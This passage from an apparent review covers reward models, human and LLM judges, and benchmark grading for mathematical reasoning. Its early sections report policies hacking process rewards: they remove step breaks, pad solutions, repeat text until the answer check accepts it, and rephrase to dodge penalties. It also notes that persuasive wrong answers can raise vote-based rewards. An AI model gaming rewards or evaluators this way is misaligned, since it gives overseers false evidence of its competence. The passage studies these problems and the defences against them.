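A poor choice of baseline, the amount subtracted from each reward, can create another exploit. One version of PURE subtracted a fixed amount for every step, which favored responses with fewer steps. If two responses both have a combined score of 0.6 and the baseline is 0.1 per step, a three-step response keeps 0.3 and a one-step response keeps 0.5. The program used blank lines to separate steps, so the policy stopped writing them. In one response, it calculated the median to the shortest side of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32 in one very long step, and got √545, about 23.3, instead of 30. The team solved this with a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps.

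Final-answer rewards did not prevent collapse in every run either. When the team doubled the weight of the step rewards, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive responses, and the answer check accepted some of them. The collapse came only five updates after the check first accepted one. Giving such responses no reward did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

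### Conditional rewards

Zhang, Shan and colleagues changed what a step score means. In their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), the reward model estimates hₜ, the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The reward for the step is

rₜ = log(1 − hₜ)

These rewards sum to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the solution never goes wrong, which is (1 − h₁) × … × (1 − hₙ). No step's reward can exceed 0, so filler steps cannot raise the total. Three real steps with h = 0.05 add up to −0.15, and ten filler steps with h = 0.02 add up to −0.20.

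The formula could still give an empty response a high reward. A harmless sentence leaves the right answer reachable, so its reward could be close to 0, the maximum, unless the reward model has learned to penalise a solution that stops without an answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues did not see a collapse when they trained a policy with the CRM. Its accuracy on MATH-500 improved during training, while accuracy with the two ordinary PRMs fell early.

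### Reward models that keep learning

A fixed PRM gives a policy time to find and exploit its mistakes. PRIME, a method introduced by Cui and colleagues, updates the PRM during training. It uses an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which shows how to obtain step scores without any step labels. Developers train a language model to distinguish responses with right answers from responses with wrong ones, scoring each response by

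log(P(response) / P₀(response))

P is the probability the model assigns to the response, and P₀ is the probability a fixed reference model assigns to it. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this score is a sum of token scores, and each token's score can serve as its reward. Padding raises the sum only if the model has learned to associate padding with right answers.

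*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME updates its process reward model (PRM) on each new batch of the policy's responses, using the correctness of their final answers as labels. PRIME then combines the PRM's token rewards with the outcome reward. If the policy discovers a phrase that scores well in wrong solutions, the next updates should lower the phrase's score. According to Gupta and Joshi, the work on PRIME also found that a PRM became less accurate as training went on if it was not updated. The method's main limitation is that it needs an answer check for the training problems, so any mistakes in that check also affect the step rewards.

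Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, prepare a PRM by training it against a second model, the generator. The generator rewrites correct steps and receives +1 if it introduces an error that the PRM misses, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM receives +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM keeps detecting older kinds of errors.

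Juneja and colleagues report that the resulting PRM improved solvers' accuracy by 3.4 points over the strongest competing PRM. A simple average of their published benchmark scores gives a lead of about 2.3 points over ReST-MCTS, one of the best competitors. Both figures come from using the PRM to guide a solver at test time, which is a weaker test than using it as a training reward. Also, the generator is meant to produce subtle errors, but some of the most damaging hacks contained no errors.

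### Step rewards only when every answer is wrong

A policy learns nothing from a final-answer reward when every response in a group receives the same reward. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that a group of eight responses will all be wrong. Before training, Agrawal and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model produced only wrong responses on 45.6% of MATH problems.

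The VeriGate method uses step scores from a process reward model (PRM) only when all the answers in a group are wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the policy learns from the answer check alone, and if all the answers are right, it receives no reward signal. The table shows the smaller model's results with and without this gate, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
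|---|---|
| Final answer only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards, always | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards, with the gate | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit came from the gate, which added 16.7 points when the reward was a product. With the gate in place, the choice between a product and VeriGate's own step rewards changed the result by only 1.1 points.

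Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improves on final-answer rewards by about 20%, or 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. These figures are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. The average gains in accuracy are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, and about two thirds of the 3.0-point gain comes from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

The larger model also lost only 1.0 point when trained on the product of step scores without the gate, while the smaller one lost 14.7. A plausible reason is that the larger model's solutions already scored well without hacking, so hacking could add less to their scores.

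VeriGate leaves some incentive to pad solutions with extra steps. When every answer in a group is wrong, each step's reward is based on the sum of its own score and all later ones. If every step scores 0.6, the first step's total is 1.8 in a three-step solution and 6.0 in a ten-step one. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every total has no effect on training, because the method subtracts the average. The proof does not cover a habit that adds the same amount to every step's score, because in a ten-step solution this raises the first step's total by ten times as much as the last step's. The gate limits the harm by ignoring step scores if any response in the group is right.

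The team also used two PRMs to compare the policies on hard problems. The policy trained on the product scored 0.51 with the PRM used in training and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd's. The VeriGate policy scored 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests it had adapted less to the training PRM's weaknesses. The result is weak evidence of better reasoning, because Math-Shepherd's PRM is poor at locating errors and both policies answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly.

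### Step rewards compared with final-answer rewards

DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, released in early 2025, listed PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts, as Cheng and colleagues recount. R1 instead popularised training on rule-based checks of the final answer. Several later studies found that step rewards can match or beat such checks. The table compares the two in each study's experiments with 7-billion-parameter models. The last column includes only MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, which all four studies used and which have many more problems than AIME or AMC.

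| Method | Step rewards | Final-answer rewards | Difference in points | Difference on the three larger benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | 49.3% | 48.3% | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| CRM | 48.5% | 43.7% | +4.9 | +1.4 |
| ScalePRM | 47.4% | 43.9% | +3.5 | +2.3 |
| VeriGate (uses both rewards) | 43.6% | 42.0% | +1.6 | +0.9 |

All the differences favour step rewards, but on the larger benchmarks they are only about 1 to 2 points. The small benchmarks can be misleading. CRM's policy solved 43.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 30.0% for final-answer rewards, a difference of only four problems. Adding final-answer rewards to CRM lowered its AIME score to 33.3%, even though the average over all six benchmarks rose slightly.

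ScalePRM's result in the table comes from rewarding the policy only for the PRM's final verdict on the whole solution. The PRM also explains its verdict on every step, but these step scores are not combined into the reward, so splitting or merging steps does not directly increase it. The explanations seem to matter, because the average was 44.1% instead of 47.4% when the PRM gave verdicts without them. When results are averaged over 16 attempts per problem instead of taken from one, ScalePRM's lead over final-answer rewards is 3.7 points.

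The comparison is not entirely equal, however. ScalePRM's PRM has 14 billion parameters and was trained on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter model, so it may have given the smaller policy information that an answer check alone could not. But the PRM needed no reference answers.

Rahman and colleagues also used the individual step verdicts in a selective rule, which starts from the PRM's verdict on the whole solution but does not penalise correct steps in bad solutions or reward wrong steps in good ones. On three benchmarks, it reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this rule also led to step inflation. The PRM found few of the errors in very long solutions, so the rule made few corrections.

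It is unclear how widely these defences will work. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. A developer can at least check for hacking by recording final-answer accuracy during training, even when it is not part of the reward. Cheng and colleagues did this in their runs with step rewards alone.

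## Human and model preference judgements

In Nagarkar and colleagues' study, the DeepSeek judge gave the correct solution to the urn problem 4.5 out of 5 and the wrong solution to the gambler's problem 3.5, with the same mark for correctness, explanation and reasoning in each case. Under the rubric in its prompt, scores of 4.5 and above are only for accurate, complete and well-reasoned work, while 3.5 to 4 means mostly correct with only minor issues. The judge took half a point off the urn solution without reporting a flaw. It rated the gambler's solution mostly correct even though the prompt included the reference solution.

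A teacher with a pass mark of 3 would have passed both solutions. People also apply such scales inconsistently. The study's human markers agreed most on correctness and less on explanation and reasoning, and their marks differed significantly on some models' answers.

With a rubric, a grader marks each response separately. In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two responses to the same problem and chooses the better one or calls a tie. Experts and language models can do either task. Public websites also collect pairwise choices from ordinary users. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and now Arena), a visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Voters have no rubric or reference answer, and someone who asks a mathematical question may not know the correct answer.

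### Turning choices into ratings

Comparing every model with every other takes many judgements, since 50 models form 1,225 pairs. Evaluators therefore usually estimate a rating for each model from whatever comparisons they have. The Bradley–Terry model gives each model a strength, β, and sets the probability that model a beats model b at

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βₐ − βᵦ)))

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's has a 73% chance. Petrov and colleagues add a term for judges' tendency to prefer the response they read first, and count a tie as half a win for each model.

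Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. A 400-point lead means a 91% chance of winning on the chess scale but a 73% chance on Petrov and colleagues' scale, so readers can't compare points between leaderboards without knowing each one's conversion.

The formula uses only differences between models' strengths, so if every model on a leaderboard improved in accuracy by the same amount, the ratings could stay the same. A rating can also rise without any gain in accuracy, because a vote for one of two wrong responses still counts as a win. When both responses are right, the choice has to depend on something other than the answer, such as the length or clarity of the explanation.

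### How users vote on mathematics

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed votes cast on the site between April and July 2025, including 8,035 on mathematical prompts. GPT-5.2 identified 2,773 of these prompts as having a definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked both responses to each prompt, and the team kept the 2,143 pairs on which the two models' marks agreed.

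| Responses | Share of pairs | Users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67% | Chose a winner 56% of the time |
| One right, one wrong | 23% | Chose the right one 74% of the time |
| Both wrong | 10% | Not reported |

Users made mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. The 74% may be too high, because the team dropped the 630 pairs on which the two models disagreed, and those probably include many of the hardest to judge.

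Users may sometimes choose arbitrarily between two right answers. They chose a winner for 79% of the more than 1,000 prompts in the full collection that contain only a greeting such as "hi there". But Jung and colleagues suspect that the style of explanation also affects votes on mathematics. They used GPT-5.2 to label styles and found that 50% of winning responses were concise, 48% elaborated on the answer and 39% had a clear formal structure. Without the same figures for losing responses, these percentages don't show that any of the styles attracts votes.

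A hypothetical example shows how much style could matter. Suppose two models are equally accurate, their responses match the shares in the table, and users initially favour neither. One developer then changes only how its model presents its responses, so that when both answers are right, the model wins an assumed 80% of the votes that name a winner. If ties count as half a win, the model's overall share of wins rises from 50% to 61%, a gain of about 80 points on the chess scale.

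If the developer instead leaves the presentation alone and makes the model right on every problem, its accuracy rises from 78.5% to 100%, but its share of wins rises only to between 55% and 58%. The exact figure depends on whether users who fail to choose the right answer vote for the wrong one or for a tie. In this example, perfect accuracy raises the share of wins less than a popular style does, because most of the rival's answers are already right and users often overlook its mistakes.

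The same incentive would apply in training if a developer used such votes as a reward. A model that could not solve a problem could still increase its reward by making its wrong answer more convincing.

In a milder example from the actual leaderboard, minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. It ranked fourth for accuracy. Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to its concise answers, clear structure and worked derivations together. Voters recognised a strong mathematical model that the overall ranking obscured, but they did not put the most accurate one first.

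Votes on the same pair of models can also change over time, even if neither model is updated. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Among the 2024 votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

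Chen and colleagues explain the rise in rejections by proposing that voters reject both responses when the better one falls below the quality they expect. If expectations rise, voters reject more pairs, even though one response is still better than the other. New voters alone cannot account for the rise, because it also appeared over time among votes from the same network address. The votes covered all subjects, not just mathematics, but an evaluator who compares marks from different years should still have graders re-mark some old responses to check whether the grading standard has changed.

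Leaderboards lose information if they count "both are bad" votes as ties. For a math prompt, such a vote may be the only sign that neither answer was right.

### Language models as judges of pairs

Language models can make pairwise choices much faster and more cheaply than people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The MT-Bench questions ranged from travel writing to economics, and only ten of the 80 were mathematical.

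The team's test on ten mathematical questions was less encouraging. GPT-4 compared answers from two much weaker models in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgements. This fell to 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 3 when it included a reference solution. In one elementary example, the answers GPT-4 was comparing misled it on a problem it could solve when asked separately. *No Free Labels* (2025) points out that MT-Bench's references were unfiltered responses from a language model, so a judge could also pick up mistakes from them.

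Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also measured two biases unrelated to correctness. When they swapped the order of two similar responses, GPT-4 made the same choice only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. Both models usually favoured the first response when their choice changed. To test for a bias towards length, the team took 23 responses that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

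Evaluators can handle position bias by asking the judge twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time, and counting a win only if the judge chooses the same response both times. Length bias is harder to handle because a longer solution may be better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the preferred responses tended to be longer in one collection and shorter in another.

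To keep style from affecting the comparison, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from pairs of right and wrong answers that GPT-4o gave to the same difficult question. Because the same model wrote both answers, they differed little in style. The benchmark has 350 pairs, 56 of them mathematical. A judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its choices conflict.

GPT-4o scored only slightly better than random guessing. The test may have been especially hard for it, since the pairs came from questions it could not answer reliably. Tan and colleagues used objectively correct answers as the standard because they expected people under time pressure to favour plausible or longer answers on such questions.

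Cao and colleagues collected response pairs, some labelled by human or AI preferences and others by a benchmark's criteria. They note that a response with the right final answer may still be harder to read, or less completely reasoned, than the alternative. A judge that always chose the right answer would therefore disagree with some voters, so agreement with user votes is a poor test of a mathematical judge.

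Two judges can disagree because they see different things in the responses or because they value different qualities. Cao and colleagues separated these causes by asking 21 language models to choose the better of two responses overall and to compare them on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. But they agreed on final-answer correctness only 66.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing, so different values do not fully explain disagreements about which answer is right.

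The weight given to each attribute also varied between judges. Gemma-3-27B's overall choices depended more on empathy than on correctness, which would make it poorly suited to judging mathematics even if it detected every mistake. Cao and colleagues kept the judges' attribute comparisons and learned new weights for them from labelled examples, which raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. Reweighting can change how much each attribute counts, but it cannot correct a judge's errors about which answer is right.

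A judge can also make the right choice for bad reasons, because with two options a guess is right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' written critiques with human ones on general prompts. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the method measures similarity to a human critique and could penalise a judge for finding a different but real fault. The same study rarely found correct answers with invalid reasoning on MATH-500, though these are more common on harder mathematical benchmarks.

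### Marking proofs

Many problems require a proof and have no short answer to match, so evaluators depend on graders. The graders may receive a reference proof and a marking scheme that assigns points to particular steps. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts marked language models' solutions to the 2025 United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Expert marking is slow and expensive, so later studies have tested whether models can do it.

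Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in reference proofs for the same six USAMO problems to produce 48 solutions, which two experts marked from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions, and their marks were within one point for 85%.

The team's main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for numerical marks. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so one difference of four points counts as much as sixteen differences of one point. The experts' kappa was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a reference proof and marking scheme, and the highest kappa without them was 0.53. The table shows four judges that had both documents. Each judge marked every solution 16 times, and the team used the most frequent of the 16 marks.

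| Judge | Weighted kappa | Average difference from the human mark |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.45 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 |

Three of the four were too generous, by up to two points out of seven. This may be partly because the team made the solutions by damaging one step of a reference proof. The result still reads like a competent proof, and its error may be harder to notice than the errors in a model's own failed attempt. The marking scheme and reference proof raised kappa by only 0.06 on average. Some small models did worse with them, because they failed to follow the reference proof and invented content.

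Ospanov and colleagues improved the marks with MABGrader. The judge first writes a justification for each possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair the justifications are, making more attempts on the marks that look most promising. The paper reports a 26.4% improvement in kappa over an earlier grading prompt, which is the average of the relative gains for four judges. Kappa rose by 0.15 or more for Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3.5-27B and by 0.08 for Kimi-K2.5, but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best judge.

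Deciding only whether a proof passes is easier than choosing among eight marks. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement between human graders on pass-or-fail decisions in competitions. According to Petrov and colleagues, the *Open Proof Corpus* (2025) found that language models can approach human performance at this task but may do worse when judging their own proofs.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested pass-or-fail judging on IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded olympiad proofs. The model judges received a correct proof and the human graders' rubric. On a sample of 200 proofs, two of three cheap open models agreed with the human decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a quarter to a hundredth of the cost. A sample of that size could miss a difference of several percentage points.

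Grayzel combined the three cheap models' verdicts on all 1,000 proofs. Accepting a proof only when all three passed it gave the highest precision, 0.855, while accepting the majority's verdict gave the highest recall, 0.912. Human graders had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed. That error rate may be tolerable when comparing models with very different success rates, but a policy in training could learn to write more proofs that the judges wrongly pass.

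Sheng and colleagues had more success with narrower questions. Their five judges for inequality problems, each checking one thing, together reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.93 against human verdicts. The team still found cases where the judges missed subtleties that a human expert had noticed.

Judges can also be too harsh. *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares a language model's marks on students' proofs with those of graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. The two groups of assistants agreed on 86.7% of marks for solution quality. The model agreed with the graduate assistants on 67.3% and with the undergraduates on 62.7%. On a late part of one problem, which built on earlier parts, the two groups agreed 93.3% of the time, but the model agreed with each group only a third of the time.

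When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error. The model usually found the error but rated it as more serious than the assistants did, and it required students to write out steps that the course allowed them to skip. Some of its low marks therefore reflect a stricter standard rather than bad mathematics, and a more detailed rubric might prevent them.

Harsh marking is not limited to proofs. On one 105-question mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o as the grader gave o3-mini 50.4%, while mathematicians gave it 74.28%.

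### Comparing proofs that are already correct

Two correct proofs can differ greatly in how easy they are to read. Petrov and colleagues use ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 competition problems, to compare models on such differences. They compare two solutions only if both reach the right answer and justify it completely. GPT-OSS-120B then judges which solution needs less heavy calculation ("computational ease") and which is easier to follow ("cognitive simplicity").

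The team asked people to make the same kind of choices. Agreement counts as 100% when two graders make the same choice, 50% when only one has a preference, and 0% when they choose opposite solutions.

| Quality | Agreement between people | Agreement of the judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Insight | 85.1% | – |
| Computational ease | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Elegance | 83.0% | – |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% | 85.3% |
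| Conciseness | 58.2% | – |

The annotators agreed well with each other on most of these qualities, including ones that sound subjective, and the judge agreed with them about as well. The evidence is limited because three of the four annotators also wrote the paper. On elegance, agreement was 89.0% among the authors but 72.7% between the authors and the outside annotator, who compared only 22 pairs for each quality.

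People agreed least about conciseness, although it seems the easiest of the five to judge. Solutions were wordy in different ways, and annotators focused on different redundant passages. Petrov and colleagues therefore replaced the choice with a measurement. A language model shortens each proof as far as it can without changing the argument, and a program divides the original length by the new one. Gemini-3.1-Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions.

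Requiring both solutions to be correct changes the ratings substantially. Petrov and colleagues also calculated the ratings with wrong and incomplete solutions included. The table shows the results for computational ease.

| Model | Accuracy | Rating, correct solutions only | Rating, all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93.4% | 1609 | 1233 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1636 | 1335 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 34.3% | 1151 | 1477 |
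| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 990 | 1305 |

Step-3.5-Flash's rating rises by 326 points when its wrong solutions are included. Many of these solutions offer a simple, high-level argument that needs little calculation but does not work. When only correct solutions are included, the ratings imply that the judge would prefer GPT-5.6-Sol's solution to Step-3.5-Flash's about 76% of the time. When all solutions are included, this falls to 35%, although neither model's accuracy has changed.

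Quality and correctness can still conflict after filtering. When Petrov and colleagues strongly urged models to be brief, the median conciseness rating rose by 1,114 points, but median accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points because models skipped essential steps. The rating did not reflect this loss because it excluded the solutions that had become incomplete. A milder request raised the rating by 634 points and lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy alongside any quality rating.

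Preference judgements are most useful for questions that answer matching cannot address, such as which of two correct proofs is clearer or more elegant. Rubric marking by a competent grader can also establish whether a proof is complete. About 65% of the mathematical prompts in Jung and colleagues' sample were ambiguous or had no definite answer, so answer matching could not be used on them. When a problem does have a definite answer, a vote is much weaker evidence of correctness than a comparison with a reliable reference answer, especially if the calculation is hard for the voter to check.

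## Settling disagreements between evaluators

Evaluators often reach different verdicts on the same response. A rule-based verifier may reject an answer that a language model accepts, or two experts may score the same proof 2 and 6 out of 7. The remedy depends on why they disagree. The table lists five causes, with examples from the urn problem, where the probability of exactly two white balls in four draws is 3/8.

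| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | A verifier rejects 3/8 because the reference answer is 0.375 | Test whether the two expressions are equal |
| Wrong or incomplete reference answer | The benchmark's makers recorded 0.735 by mistake | Solve the problem again, correct the reference and rescore every model |
| Ambiguous question | The question does not say whether each ball goes back into the urn | Add the missing condition, accept both answers or drop the problem |
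| Mistaken evaluator | A judge accepts 0.357 | Have a more reliable evaluator check the disputed point |
| Different targets | A response reaches 3/8 through faulty steps, so an answer check passes it and a proof grader fails it | Report both scores |

If the balls are not put back after each draw, there are 15 ways to draw four of the six, and 9 of them include exactly two white balls, so the probability is 9/15, or 0.6. A solver who answers 0.6 to the ambiguous question has made no mistake, and evaluators cannot find out which version its author meant by marking more carefully. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes experts fixing such problems by adding the assumptions that make the answer unique.

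Patterns across many responses can help identify the cause of a disagreement. If the answers a verifier rejects come from unrelated problems but share a format, the likely cause is notation. If several strong models give the same answer to a problem and it differs from the reference, someone should check the reference and the question. If two graders agree on every mathematical point but give different marks, they are probably applying different standards.

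### Facts and opinions

Some disputes are about facts, such as whether 3/8 equals 0.375 or whether a step follows from the one before. An adjudicator should settle these by examining the evidence and deciding who is right. A useful test for such disputes is whether a calculation or a counterexample could oblige a competent marker to change the verdict. A disagreement about whether a proof is elegant fails this test.

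An adjudicator should look at the markers' reasons as well as their marks. Suppose three markers give a proof 7 out of 7 and a fourth gives it 1 because the proof divides by zero at an essential step. The average is 5.5, but if the fourth marker is right, the other three missed the error and the proof deserves 1.

Averaging makes more sense for opinions. If markers' scores for clarity vary independently around a common value with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of four scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Averaging also reduces the influence of one unusually harsh marker.

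The main objection to averaging is that it can hide disagreement. An explanation marked 1, 1, 7 and 7 has the same average as one marked 4 by all four evaluators, but the first suits half its readers very well and the second is mediocre for everyone. Evaluators should therefore publish the spread of marks alongside the average. Averaging also preserves any bias the evaluators share, such as a liking for long answers.

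Marks for proofs often depend on both fact and convention. An adjudicator can establish whether a proof omits a case, but the number of points to deduct for the omission is a convention, which a more detailed marking scheme can settle.

### Reference answers that are wrong

Evaluators usually treat the reference answer as final, but an answer that doesn't match it can still be correct. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined a training set that other researchers had built to study learning from wrong labels. Its labels were answers by a Qwen2.5 model that did not match the reference answers. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of these supposedly wrong labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers and the reference gave only one, and in other cases the original check had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

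Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used Math-Verify to compare the labels with the lists. GPT-5 rechecked labels that still appeared to be wrong. People examined 100 random cases, added any errors to the judge's prompt, and repeated this with a new sample. The last sample contained no errors. A judge that erred 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of making no errors in 100 cases, so this judge's error rate was probably below 3%.

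The training set contained only answers that had failed the first check, so the 16.4% is not the share of wrong reference answers in the original collection. The estimate is also somewhat uncertain. In an initial sample of 20 labels, Zhu and Kang found 8 that were correct. If the true share were 16.4%, a result that high would occur only about once in 100 samples, so either the sample was unrepresentative by chance or the later procedure missed some correct labels.

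The correct labels had made training on wrong labels look less harmful than it was. After removing the correct labels, Zhu and Kang found that a model trained only on wrong labels scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels. According to Gupta and Joshi, a correction for random reward errors did not help with these labels, even with the true error rates. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

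Established benchmarks contain wrong reference answers too. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that a manual check of a harder subset of GSM8K found two, about 2% of the subset. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions. The same project produced GSM8K-Platinum, a revised version of GSM8K. After the revision, the leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary word problems, so faulty references did not explain all their errors.

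An error rate of 2% in the reference answers matters much more for strong models than for weak ones. Suppose a model never reproduces a mistaken reference. If it solves 60% of the problems, only about 3% of its answers marked wrong are right, but if it solves 99%, about two thirds of them are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* similarly reports that benchmark flaws accounted for 63% of the apparent errors that experts audited. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of calculations in theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues also found that several answers first marked wrong were right.

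Auditing only the answers marked wrong can bias the results, because it can raise a model's score but never lower it. Such an audit misses cases where a model got credit for matching an incorrect reference answer.

### A procedure for marking a benchmark

An evaluator can combine automatic checks with a limited amount of human marking. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 problems. A rule-based verifier accepts 740 of the answers, then a language model rechecks the other 260 and accepts 60. People examine those 60 conflicts. They also mark random samples of the answers that raised no conflict, taking 100 of the 740 that the verifier accepted and 100 of the 200 that both checks rejected.

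| Group | Answers | Marked by people | Found correct | Estimated correct in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules accept | 740 | 100 | 99 | 733 |
| Rules reject, model accepts | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Both reject | 200 | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | – | 788 |

The estimated accuracy is 78.8%, compared with 74.0% for the rules alone and 80.0% for the rules and the model together. People had to mark about a quarter of the answers. The estimate has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, mostly because people marked only 100 of the 740 accepted answers.

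The random samples are meant to catch errors that the automatic checks share, such as rejecting a correct answer because the reference is wrong. The people marking the samples should solve each problem before they see the reference or the verdicts, because anyone who only compares the answer with the reference will repeat the reference's mistakes.

If the markers find that a reference answer is wrong, the evaluator should correct it and rescore every model's answer to that problem. Correcting only the score of the model whose answer exposed the mistake would give that model an unfair advantage.

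### Correcting scores for known error rates

Human marks on a sample can also correct an automatic score for a much larger set of answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

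Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects.

The example verifier in the first section has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. It accepts 86% of the stronger model's answers, so the corrected accuracy is (0.86 + 0.50 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.36/0.45, or 80%. It accepts 59% of the weaker model's answers, and the same calculation gives 0.09/0.45, or 20%.

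The denominator is the index J from the analysis of random reward errors. When J is small, the formula magnifies any error in its inputs. Here J is 0.45, so a 1-point error in the observed rate becomes a 2.2-point error in the corrected rate.

The correction may not be worth making. An evaluator with 200 randomly chosen human marks could ignore the verifier and report the share of those answers that are correct. For the stronger model, that estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. The corrected estimate has a margin of about 9 points if the same 200 marks are used to estimate sensitivity and specificity, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. Lee and colleagues derive when the correction is more precise. For a model that is right half the time, sensitivity and specificity must both be at least 85% if they are equal. None of the seven judges they tested against Chatbot Arena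 votes was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

#### Error rates that differ between models

Estimating a verifier's error rates once and reusing them for every model saves labour, but it can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose a second model also solves 80% of the problems but writes more persuasive wrong answers, so the verifier rejects only 30% of them and accepts 90% of the model's answers overall. With the first model's error rates, the formula gives the second model an accuracy of 88.9%. The correction has increased the measured gap between the two equally accurate models from 4 points to 8.9.

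*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in a comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and biology questions. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
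| Formula, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 | +14.9 |

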